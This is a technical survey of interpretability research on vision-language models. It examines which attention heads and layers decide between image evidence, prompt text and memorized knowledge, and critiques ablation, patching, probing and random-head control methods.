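When an image conflicts with what a model has learned about an object, the model often follows the image even when asked what the object usually looks like. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked both "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" The models named the colour shown correctly at least 86% of the time. They named the usual colour correctly more than 90% of the time when the picture had its natural colours, but only between 18% and 56% of the time when it was recoloured.

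To find where the model chooses between the colours, Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture fixed and copied activations between the "here" and "usually" runs at the position where the model answers. The critical window, which they define as the shortest stretch of layers that accounts for at least 80% of the effect of copying, covered 7 to 16 layers and began between 52% and 76% of the way through the backbone. Copying from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed half of the answers at an earlier layer than copying in the other direction, 3 layers earlier in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 19 layers earlier in LLaVA-NeXT.

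They then patched single heads and selected those whose effects were more than two standard deviations from the average. These made up 2.5–4.8% of all heads, but that share is weak evidence of how few heads the model uses, because about 4.6% of values in a normal distribution lie that far out. The share also includes heads that worked against the patch. Heads that promoted the copied answer made up only 1.6–3.8%.

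The ablations are more informative. Switching off the promoting heads changed most "usually" answers to the colour shown, but hardly any "here" answers to the usual colour. The researchers then repeated the search, keeping the question fixed and switching the picture between natural and altered colours. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the competing colour in each case.

| Model | "Usually" answers, heads found by changing the question | "Here" answers, same heads | "Usually" answers, heads found by changing the picture | "Here" answers, same heads |
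|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory. The first two columns fit that conclusion well, but the last two qualify it. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads found by changing the picture affected "here" answers more than "usually" answers, so seeing the colour also depends on particular heads in those models. Ablation may disrupt it less because colour can reach the answer by several routes, as Salazar and colleagues found when they blocked the route their model normally used for recognising objects.

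The researchers also acknowledge that the two questions differ in their instruction, so a head that responds to "usually" might carry the instruction to ignore the image, or it might retrieve the fact that strawberries are red. Some of the late heads do seem to write the answer itself, since a logit lens on their outputs usually shows the colour among the top 20 tokens. Most of the selected heads don't, and in Qwen and LLaVA they shift attention away from the image when the question contains "usually".

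A test on a second dataset, with conflicts such as a cube-shaped watermelon, identified nearly all the same promoting heads. Switching them off changed 38–59% of answers about what is usual and 4–14% of answers about the picture. But this test also compared two instructions and had only 17 to 33 usable items per model.

The patching covers only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, 73 of 467 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It therefore shows how a model ignores a blue strawberry when it answers correctly. It does not show whether the same heads are too weak or never become active when the model wrongly answers "blue".

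### Information that survives without winning

A model's memorized knowledge can also override the image. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that is shown a horse with the wrong number of legs and answers "4", although the prompt tells it to consider only the image. When told to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red rind, the same model makes the opposite error and says that watermelons are red on the outside.

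One explanation for the error on the horse is that the vision encoder loses the extra leg. To test this, the researchers trained a decoder to redraw images from the visual tokens' hidden states at the last layer of three models. They trained it only on ordinary images, with no altered animals. When it redrew pictures of altered animals, human checkers found the altered leg count in 93–98% of the drawings, even though the models had answered almost every question about these pictures wrong.

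Li and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence and fail to use it. The drawings show that the information isn't lost, but a decoder can redraw five legs even if nothing has counted them, just as a photocopier can. The model may still fail to derive the number five from the picture's layout, which is a different failure from encoding the number but answering from memory instead.

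For the second half of the study, they built a benchmark called WhatIfVis, in which each altered picture has a written equivalent. For example, a model either sees the Eiffel Tower in a desert or reads that it stands in one. Each question comes with an instruction to use this evidence or to ignore it, and the strictest score requires the model to obey both instructions. The original models succeeded too rarely for the researchers to find the layers involved, so they first fine-tuned the models on the task. They then patched the fine-tuned models and located the choice between evidence and memory in a narrow band of layers in all six, at depths that varied by architecture.

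They then looked for a single direction $u$, of length 1, in the hidden state $h$ at the last position. To steer the model, they replace only the part of the state along that direction with a constant $c$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - u u^{\top} h + c\,u$$

Steering replaces the state's component along a direction with a constant. For example, if the state is (3, 4), the direction is (1, 0) and the constant is −2, the new state is (−2, 4). One constant makes the model follow the image and another makes it answer from memory. The direction came from the fine-tuned models but also worked in the original ones. Even with no instruction in the prompt, steering controlled which source the original models used better than they did on their own. Fine-tuning therefore can't have created the control from nothing, but the original models may not normally use this direction when they choose between the image and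 memory.

### Does text win, or vision?

Most of the contradiction disappears when the two kinds of conflict are separated. Rudman and colleagues and Lietzow and colleagues both used colour questions built from the same dataset. Models chose a false colour in the prompt over the colour in the image 80–99% of the time, but they often chose the colour in the image over one they had to remember. The same model can do both because a remembered colour, unlike one stated in the prompt, appears nowhere in the input. Three researchers, including Rudman and Golovanevsky, worked on both papers.

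Memory beat the image on the horse's legs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected most of the false objects in Jiang and colleagues' questions, so the sources do not always rank prompt first, image second and memory last. The result also seems to depend on how clearly the model can see the answer in the image. The colour of a large object is easy to make out, but a count of seven mugs or five legs is much less certain, and the prompt or memory tends to win in those cases.

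The instruction also changes the outcome, though not reliably in the intended direction. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* reports that, with the picture first, telling GPT-5.4 to consider typed and visual evidence jointly moved its score from +2, almost perfectly balanced, to +71. Jiang and colleagues found that false claims also cause the same kind of error when the prompt asks a question instead of requesting a description.

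Differences between models are at least as large. On the same false-premise questions, LLaVA-7B accepted 86% of the false objects and Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 29%. With the recoloured pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the usual colour 56% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT-7B did so 22% of the time. Results from one model family may well not generalize to others.

The studies of attention heads don't point to a single switch between text and vision either. The copying heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, while the heads that help a model answer from memory are in the second half of the layers. None of the top ten copying heads in Qwen2-VL-7B is among the 21 heads that promote answers from memory in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, these are different generations of the model, and Lietzow and colleagues intervened only at the last position, so they could have missed a head that picks up a false word earlier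 in the prompt.

Lietzow and colleagues propose separating these influences by crossing the two questions with the two versions of each picture. A fuller version would add a false premise and use one model throughout. The model would answer "What colour is this strawberry?", "What colour is this green strawberry?" and "What colour is a strawberry usually?" for a picture of a blue strawberry, and then for a picture of a red one. If the same heads affected the answers to the second and third questions, that would be better evidence for a single mechanism.

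### Do these heads explain ordinary disagreement?

In a test such as REST, the model sees one version of each question at a time, so it has no false number to copy or second source to reject. Heads that pass on a false premise therefore have no obvious role in such a test.

When Rudman and colleagues ablated the copying heads, accuracy on neutral counting questions changed by −0.9 to +4.4 points, and accuracy on POPE rose by at most one point. So although these heads account for nearly all the false counts in the staged test, they seem to contribute little to ordinary object hallucination.

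Conflict with memory is a more plausible link, because it can arise without anyone deliberately creating it. A maths problem may resemble a famous one but have different numbers, and the model has to use the numbers on the page instead of the answer it memorized. Li and colleagues found that models followed instructions to use or ignore evidence far more reliably when the evidence was a typed sentence than when it was a picture, and the difference grew with model size. If the same is true of maths problems, wrong answers should match the famous problem's answer more often when the problem is shown as a picture than when it is typed.

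Results on passages shown as images make that prediction less certain. Like REST's images, these passages contain written words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 followed them more than passages given as text. Images may therefore influence the answer less than text only when they show scenes and objects, or only in some models.

The form of a passage can also matter when no source contradicts another. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* gave models one useful passage, either typed or as a picture, among nine irrelevant typed ones. When the useful passage was in the middle, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.6 points higher with the picture than with the typed version, on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference answers. The picture may have helped because it stood out as the only one in the prompt. Showing one of the irrelevant passages as a picture would test that.

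A direct test would start with questions that a model answers correctly as text but incorrectly as images. Researchers would ablate the copying heads, the driving heads or the memory heads while the model answered the image versions, then compare the number of answers this corrected with the number corrected by ablating random heads in the same layers. They would also have to count the image questions that the model answered correctly before ablation but incorrectly after it. If ablating the selected heads corrected no more answers than ablating random ones, ordinary disagreement would have to have another cause, perhaps the late processing of images that Nikankin and colleagues found.

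## Testing whether a proposed mechanism is real

A claim about a mechanism needs as much scrutiny as a gain on a benchmark. Suppose researchers conclude that 20 attention heads make a model report a chair that isn't in the photograph, because switching off those heads reduced the model's false claims about chairs. That result alone is weak evidence, because many disturbances make a model less likely to answer "Yes".

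### Random heads of matched number and depth

Switching off 20 random heads shows how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. The random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because an early disturbance passes through more of the network than a late one. Jiang and colleagues drew five random sets from all layers, matching the selected heads in number but not in depth, so depth could explain part of the difference in effect.

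Comparing selected attention heads with random heads from the same layers can leave little evidence that the selected ones matter. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looks for heads that make a model follow a misleading label written on a picture, such as "DOG" on a drawing of a cat. On easy and medium questions, switching off the random heads gave almost the same accuracy as switching off the selected ones. On hard questions, switching off the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166, or 0.9 percentage points. The study used one random set per difficulty level and doesn't claim that its selection is better than chance in these models.

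One random set is not enough. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the selected set, the chance of ranking that high by luck is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

However large the difference, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/2 with one random set and 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 sets.

### Necessity, sufficiency and new questions

As with activation patching, necessity and sufficiency need separate tests. Switching attention heads off tests only whether they are necessary for the hallucination. To test whether they are sufficient, researchers can copy the heads' activations from a run in which the model hallucinates a chair into a run in which it does not.

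Even switching off an attention head is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, showed this in GPT-2 small, a text-only model. Each layer ends by mixing its heads' outputs in a matrix multiplication, after which no part of the result belongs to a single head. Huang compared a naive ablation that didn't account for this mixing with a corrected one applied before it. For the same copying task, the two methods identified sets of five important heads with no head in common. Huang also warns against measuring the effect on a task the model can barely do, because accuracy that is already near zero can't fall much further.

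The test questions should differ from those used to find the heads. If 1,000 heads have no effect, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best head will still seem to change accuracy by about three points. Testing that head on new questions would show that the change was luck. In Huang's corrected experiment, the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on two separate sets of questions (a correlation of 0.974). On the second set, the top five heads had a larger effect than nearly all of 1,000 random draws.

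### Other models and unrelated abilities

The second attention head in layer 20 of one model has no counterpart in another, so testing a second model means repeating the whole search. The second model should also have a different language backbone. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share many of the heads that copy false numbers from a prompt, but both were built on Qwen2, so their results are not fully independent.

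Researchers also have to check that the change leaves unrelated abilities intact. In the study of misleading labels, switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy on pictures without labels by 0.13 points, while switching off random heads lowered it by 0.44 points, so the selected heads had a small advantage on this check.

All these comparisons work best when the control differs in only one respect, but Hegde and colleagues' projector swap changed more than one. Another useful control is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. If a method also finds "chair heads" in an untrained model, its findings in the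 trained model need an explanation other than learning.

### Heads that attend to the right part of an image

Many studies look for important heads by measuring where they attend. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested two such scores. One identifies Gandikota and Bau's "gaze heads", which attend to the correct panel of a comic strip when a question refers to it by position. The other identifies Park and colleagues' "visual retrieval heads", which attend to an object named in the prompt. Gandikota and Bau supported their claim by redirecting the heads' attention, and Park and colleagues supported theirs by blocking it. Both teams used only one random set of heads for comparison.

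Kadir and Sonntag broke the scores down into three choices:

- the question, which refers to part of an image by position or by naming an object;
- the tokens whose attention they measure, which are the question's words, the last token of the prompt or the words of the answer;
- the images, which are comics or COCO photographs.

This gave 12 combinations. For each, they selected the 100 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, about 9% of the total. Selections from two halves of the same data shared 96–99 heads. Typically, 84 heads remained when the images changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when the tokens changed. Two researchers could therefore find quite different "visual heads" in the same model if they measured attention from different words.

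They then ran two tests on every selection of heads, using ImageNet photographs that had not been used in the search. In the steering test, the model saw a grid of four photographs, with one answer option per photograph. The researchers forced the heads to attend to one photograph and measured how much more probable its option was than when they forced the heads to attend to another. In the masking test, they blocked the heads' attention to the image but not to the text, which is a milder ablation than switching the heads off. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell and subtracted the fall for an unrelated photograph.

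The table shows the results in percentage points for four of the selections made with COCO photographs. The random figures are averages over 20 sets from the same layers, except the masking figure in the first row, which is an average over 250.

| Question and tokens used to select heads | Steering: selected | Steering: random | Masking: selected | Masking: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named object, question's words | 14.8 | 14.7 | 12.6 | −0.1 |
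| Named object, last token | −13.2 | 25.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Position, question's words | 16.9 | −5.6 | 3.6 | −0.3 |
| Position, last token | 15.9 | 9.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The effect of masking clearly depended on which heads were selected. Masking the heads in the first row lowered the probability of the correct answer from 99.5% to about 88%, while masking random heads did almost nothing. The effect was 19 standard deviations above the average of the 250 random sets, and it came entirely from masking at the words of the question and the answer options. This fits Salazar and colleagues' finding that a model relies more on the question's words when the prompt lists the possible answers.

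The question about an unrelated photograph was a poor check for general damage because the model was already near chance on it, at about 22%, so its accuracy could hardly fall. Kadir and Sonntag therefore added a question that the model could answer from the text alone, and masking the selected heads' attention to the image did not change that answer. They also masked sets of heads chosen to cause general damage, including whole layers and 400 random heads, and the score never exceeded 2.5 points. The 100 heads that attend most to images scored −0.2, so a head's heavy attention to the image doesn't show that the model needs it.

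Masking the gaze heads' own combination (last row) had no effect, but this doesn't show that the model never needs them. The gaze heads were identified using questions about a panel's position, and they might matter more for those than for the test's questions about what a photograph shows.

### When the choice of random heads changes the verdict

None of the 12 selections steered the model significantly better than random heads from the same layers. In the third row of the table, the selected heads scored 16.9 points against an average of −5.6 for the random sets, but four of the 20 random sets did at least as well. Individual random sets scored from −34 to +84 points, so a researcher who used only one for comparison could have concluded that the selected heads were very effective or that they were much worse than random ones.

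Even a tiny p-value can't show that a chosen set of heads beats random sets in general if the comparison uses only one random set. On 11 other tasks, a set of 20 gaze heads scored 13.9 points and one random set of 20 scored 10.2, with $p = 3 \times 10^{-10}$. That calculation accounts for variation between questions but not between random sets, so it shows only that the gaze heads beat that one random set.

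The result also depends on how the random heads are matched to the selected ones. Four selections beat all 20 random sets at steering when the random heads also had to match the selected ones in how much they attend to images, but none did when the heads were matched only by layer. In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which looks for heads involved in comparing images, heads matched by attention closed about 40% of the gap between selected and random heads in one comparison and did no better than random heads in the other three. How much of a selection's advantage comes from its attention therefore has to be measured case by case.

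The result of steering also depends on its strength. Kadir and Sonntag used the setting in the gaze heads' published code, which adds 10,000 to the chosen region's attention scores before they become weights. This forces the heads to ignore everything else, including the text, which may disrupt their other functions. In a small trial, they instead added 3 to the region's scores and subtracted 3 from those of the rest of the image, which still favours the region about 400 to 1. The selection in the first row then scored 78.9 points, against an average of 20.4 for random sets. The trial had only five random sets, so $p$ couldn't fall below 1/6, but it suggests that the failure at full strength may be due to the method of steering.

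### Answers that can be read but not moved

A probe can sometimes find the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen models on pictures altered so that the true count differed from the familiar one. When the models gave the familiar count, a probe assigned more than 50% probability to the true count at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. The probes had more than one layer, so they may have computed part of the count themselves.

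A successful probe doesn't show where a mechanism is. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, but interventions had an effect only in part of the network. Words such as "True" and "False" in the prompts were enough to identify the task.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether answers that can be read from a model's middle layers influence its output. It collected 200 wrong answers to adversarial POPE questions from each of three models and applied the logit lens to their middle layers. The right answer was the top candidate in at least one of those layers in 74.5% of errors for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% for InternVL3-8B.

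These figures probably overstate how often the models held the right answer. The search covered 12 to 21 layers per model and counted the right answer as present if it was readable in any one of them. More importantly, the right answer was readable in 95–100% of cases where the model wrongly said "No", but in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly said "Yes". The middle layers seem to favour "Yes" in nearly all errors, so the lens recovers the right answer mainly when it is "Yes". The InternVL3 figure also conflicts with one of the paper's tables, in which half of that model's errors had no readable right answer.

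To test for a causal effect, Zhang copied middle-layer states from a question the model had answered correctly into each failed run. The two questions always had opposite right answers, so the copied states couldn't correct a run just by carrying over the other question's answer. The model switched to the right answer in 0 of 50 cases for LLaVA and 0 of 44 for Qwen. For InternVL3, it switched in at most 1 of 50 cases at any layer and position.

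Zhang concludes that the readable answer has no causal influence, but the design makes a null result likely. Suppose a photograph shows a chair and the model says there is none. The copied state has to come from a question whose right answer is "No". If that state carries its answer, it pushes the model towards "No" again, so the patch would fail to produce "Yes" even if this layer controlled the answer. A more informative test would remove the "Yes" signal from the failed run and measure whether "Yes" became less likely.

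### The head that changed 13 answers

Copying the output of one head at a time also had almost no effect in LLaVA and Qwen. The paper reports no changes in 12,600 runs for Qwen, although the numbers of layers, positions, heads and question pairs it lists multiply to 100,800. In InternVL3, however, copying the output of head 2 in layer 20 corrected 13 of 50 wrong answers.

Zhang repeated the test on 50 new pairs and added several controls:

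| What replaced the head's output | Answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Its output from the other question | 16 of 50 |
| Random numbers of the same overall size | 7 of 50 |
| Zeros | 5 of 50 |
| Same patch, neighbouring head in the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Same patch, head in the layer before | 3 of 50 |

The result held up on new questions, so it wasn't just a product of picking the best of many heads by chance. The location of the patch clearly mattered too. Whether its contents mattered is less certain, because the difference between patching in the real output and patching in random numbers could be due to chance ($p = 0.056$).

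The head also doesn't seem to carry the answer. Its output never put "Yes" or "No" among the top five tokens in the logit lens, and it directed 96% of its attention to its own position. Since the copied output came from a question with the opposite answer, the patch may have worked by disrupting something that favoured the wrong answer. This would also explain why patching in random numbers or zeros corrected some answers.

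Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 both use Qwen2 as their language backbone, yet only InternVL3 had such a head. Zhang doesn't claim the finding applies to other models.

### What a null result can mean

If intervening on information inside a model doesn't change its answer, the model may not be using that information to answer. Cho and Park found that directions that predicted disagreement had no more effect than random ones, and this is the most natural explanation. *Seen but Unsaid* reports a similar result for a direction found by a probe. In two models, steering along that direction never beat the average of ten random directions by five points or more, at any strength tried.

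The role may also be spread over many components. Kadir and Sonntag found 79 heads shared by two of their comic-based selections. Masking all of them lowered the score by 3.3 points more than masking random heads, but masking random subsets of about 20 of them had no detectable effect. Someone who tested these heads only in small groups could have dismissed all of them. Redundancy can hide a role in the same way. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports signs that models compensate for interventions, but infers this only from the models' behaviour.

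The intervention may also be too weak, too strong or aimed at the wrong thing. Zhang's patches may have been aimed at the wrong answer, and Kadir and Sonntag's steering may have been too strong. Small samples add to the problem, since even 0 changes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

Researchers can narrow down these explanations by first checking that the intervention works where it should, and by testing larger groups of components and several intervention strengths. In Zhang's experiment, they could take a question that the model correctly answered "Yes", insert the state from a "No" question, and check whether the answer changes to "No". If it does, that layer can influence the answer, and the null result on the errors needs a different explanation. If the answer doesn't change even when they patch a late layer, the patch may be faulty.

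### Is low attention to the image a warning sign?

In many explanations of hallucination, the model pays too little attention to the image. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. For each word, they measured how every head divided its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the reply so far. They compared hallucinated words with supported ones in captions of 500 photographs and in answers to 9,000 POPE questions.

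Some heads attended less to the image at hallucinated words and others attended more. The overall difference in image attention reversed direction between POPE and captions, and the layers with the strongest effect differed between the models. When the researchers sorted LLaVA's hallucinated caption words into three groups by attention pattern, one group had unusually high attention to the image. A fix that raises every head's attention to the image may therefore help with only some hallucinations.

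Attention is still informative when each head is treated separately. Wang and colleagues calculated how each head normally divides its attention into four shares on supported words, and called a departure from this pattern a "role-break". For example, if a head normally gives 40% of its attention to the image, with a standard deviation of 5 points, giving 50% is a departure of +2 standard deviations. A linear classifier using every head's departures detected hallucinations with an AUC of 0.90–0.99 in the four combinations of model and task. Shuffling the heads' identities lowered the AUC for Qwen's captions from 0.90 to 0.74. Across six models, image attention alone did nearly as well as all four shares if each head had its own weight.

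This works well as a detector but doesn't establish that broken roles cause hallucination. Raw attention shares worked about as well as departures from a normal role, so the detector's success doesn't depend on the idea of a role. The researchers say they can't tell whether the pattern causes hallucination, results from it or reflects an attempt to correct it, because they didn't intervene on the heads.

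For POPE, the design suggests that the attention pattern is a consequence of the answer. The researchers inserted both "Yes" and "No" as the reply to every question and measured attention from the inserted word, so the pattern arose after the answer was in place and can't have caused it. Reversing the answers that the detector flagged improved POPE scores by 2.8 points on average, but this changes the output without testing any mechanism.

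### Larger and closed models

Most studies of model internals use open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, is still among the most common. Wang and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters. Kadir and Sonntag tested a model as large as Qwen3-VL-32B, but they used a compressed version and tested only steering, the less reliable of their two measures.

Their masking results carried over only partly to other models. Masking heads selected with a named object and the question's words also had an effect in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but of only 5.4 and 2.9 points, compared with 12.6 in the 8B model. On five further models, including three from outside the Qwen family, masking heads selected with the words of the question or answer had a larger effect than masking a random set in all 25 cases. Each comparison used only one random set, but the effects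 of random sets had varied much less under masking than under steering.

The newer Qwen3.5-9B did not fit the pattern. Masking heads selected using the last token lowered its score by 22.3 points, about as much as masking those selected using other words. Its design may explain this. Wang and colleagues note that only 8 of its 32 layers use full attention, with 16 heads each. If the search was limited to those 128 heads, any two selections of 100 would share at least 72. A method that isolates a small group of heads in one model can therefore select most of them in another, and newer designs may need different tests.

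Kadir and Sonntag's setting also differs from ordinary use, because they measured the probability of a single letter and turned off reasoning in models that reason by default. A model that writes out its reasoning can attend to the image again as it writes, so heads that are essential for a one-letter answer may matter less.

An arXiv search in October 2026 found no study of a closed multimodal model's internals, though it didn't cover the companies' own websites. Outside researchers can't patch or mask parts of these models. They can compare answers, and token probabilities where a service provides them, but neither shows whether the heads found in small open models have counterparts in the larger closed ones.
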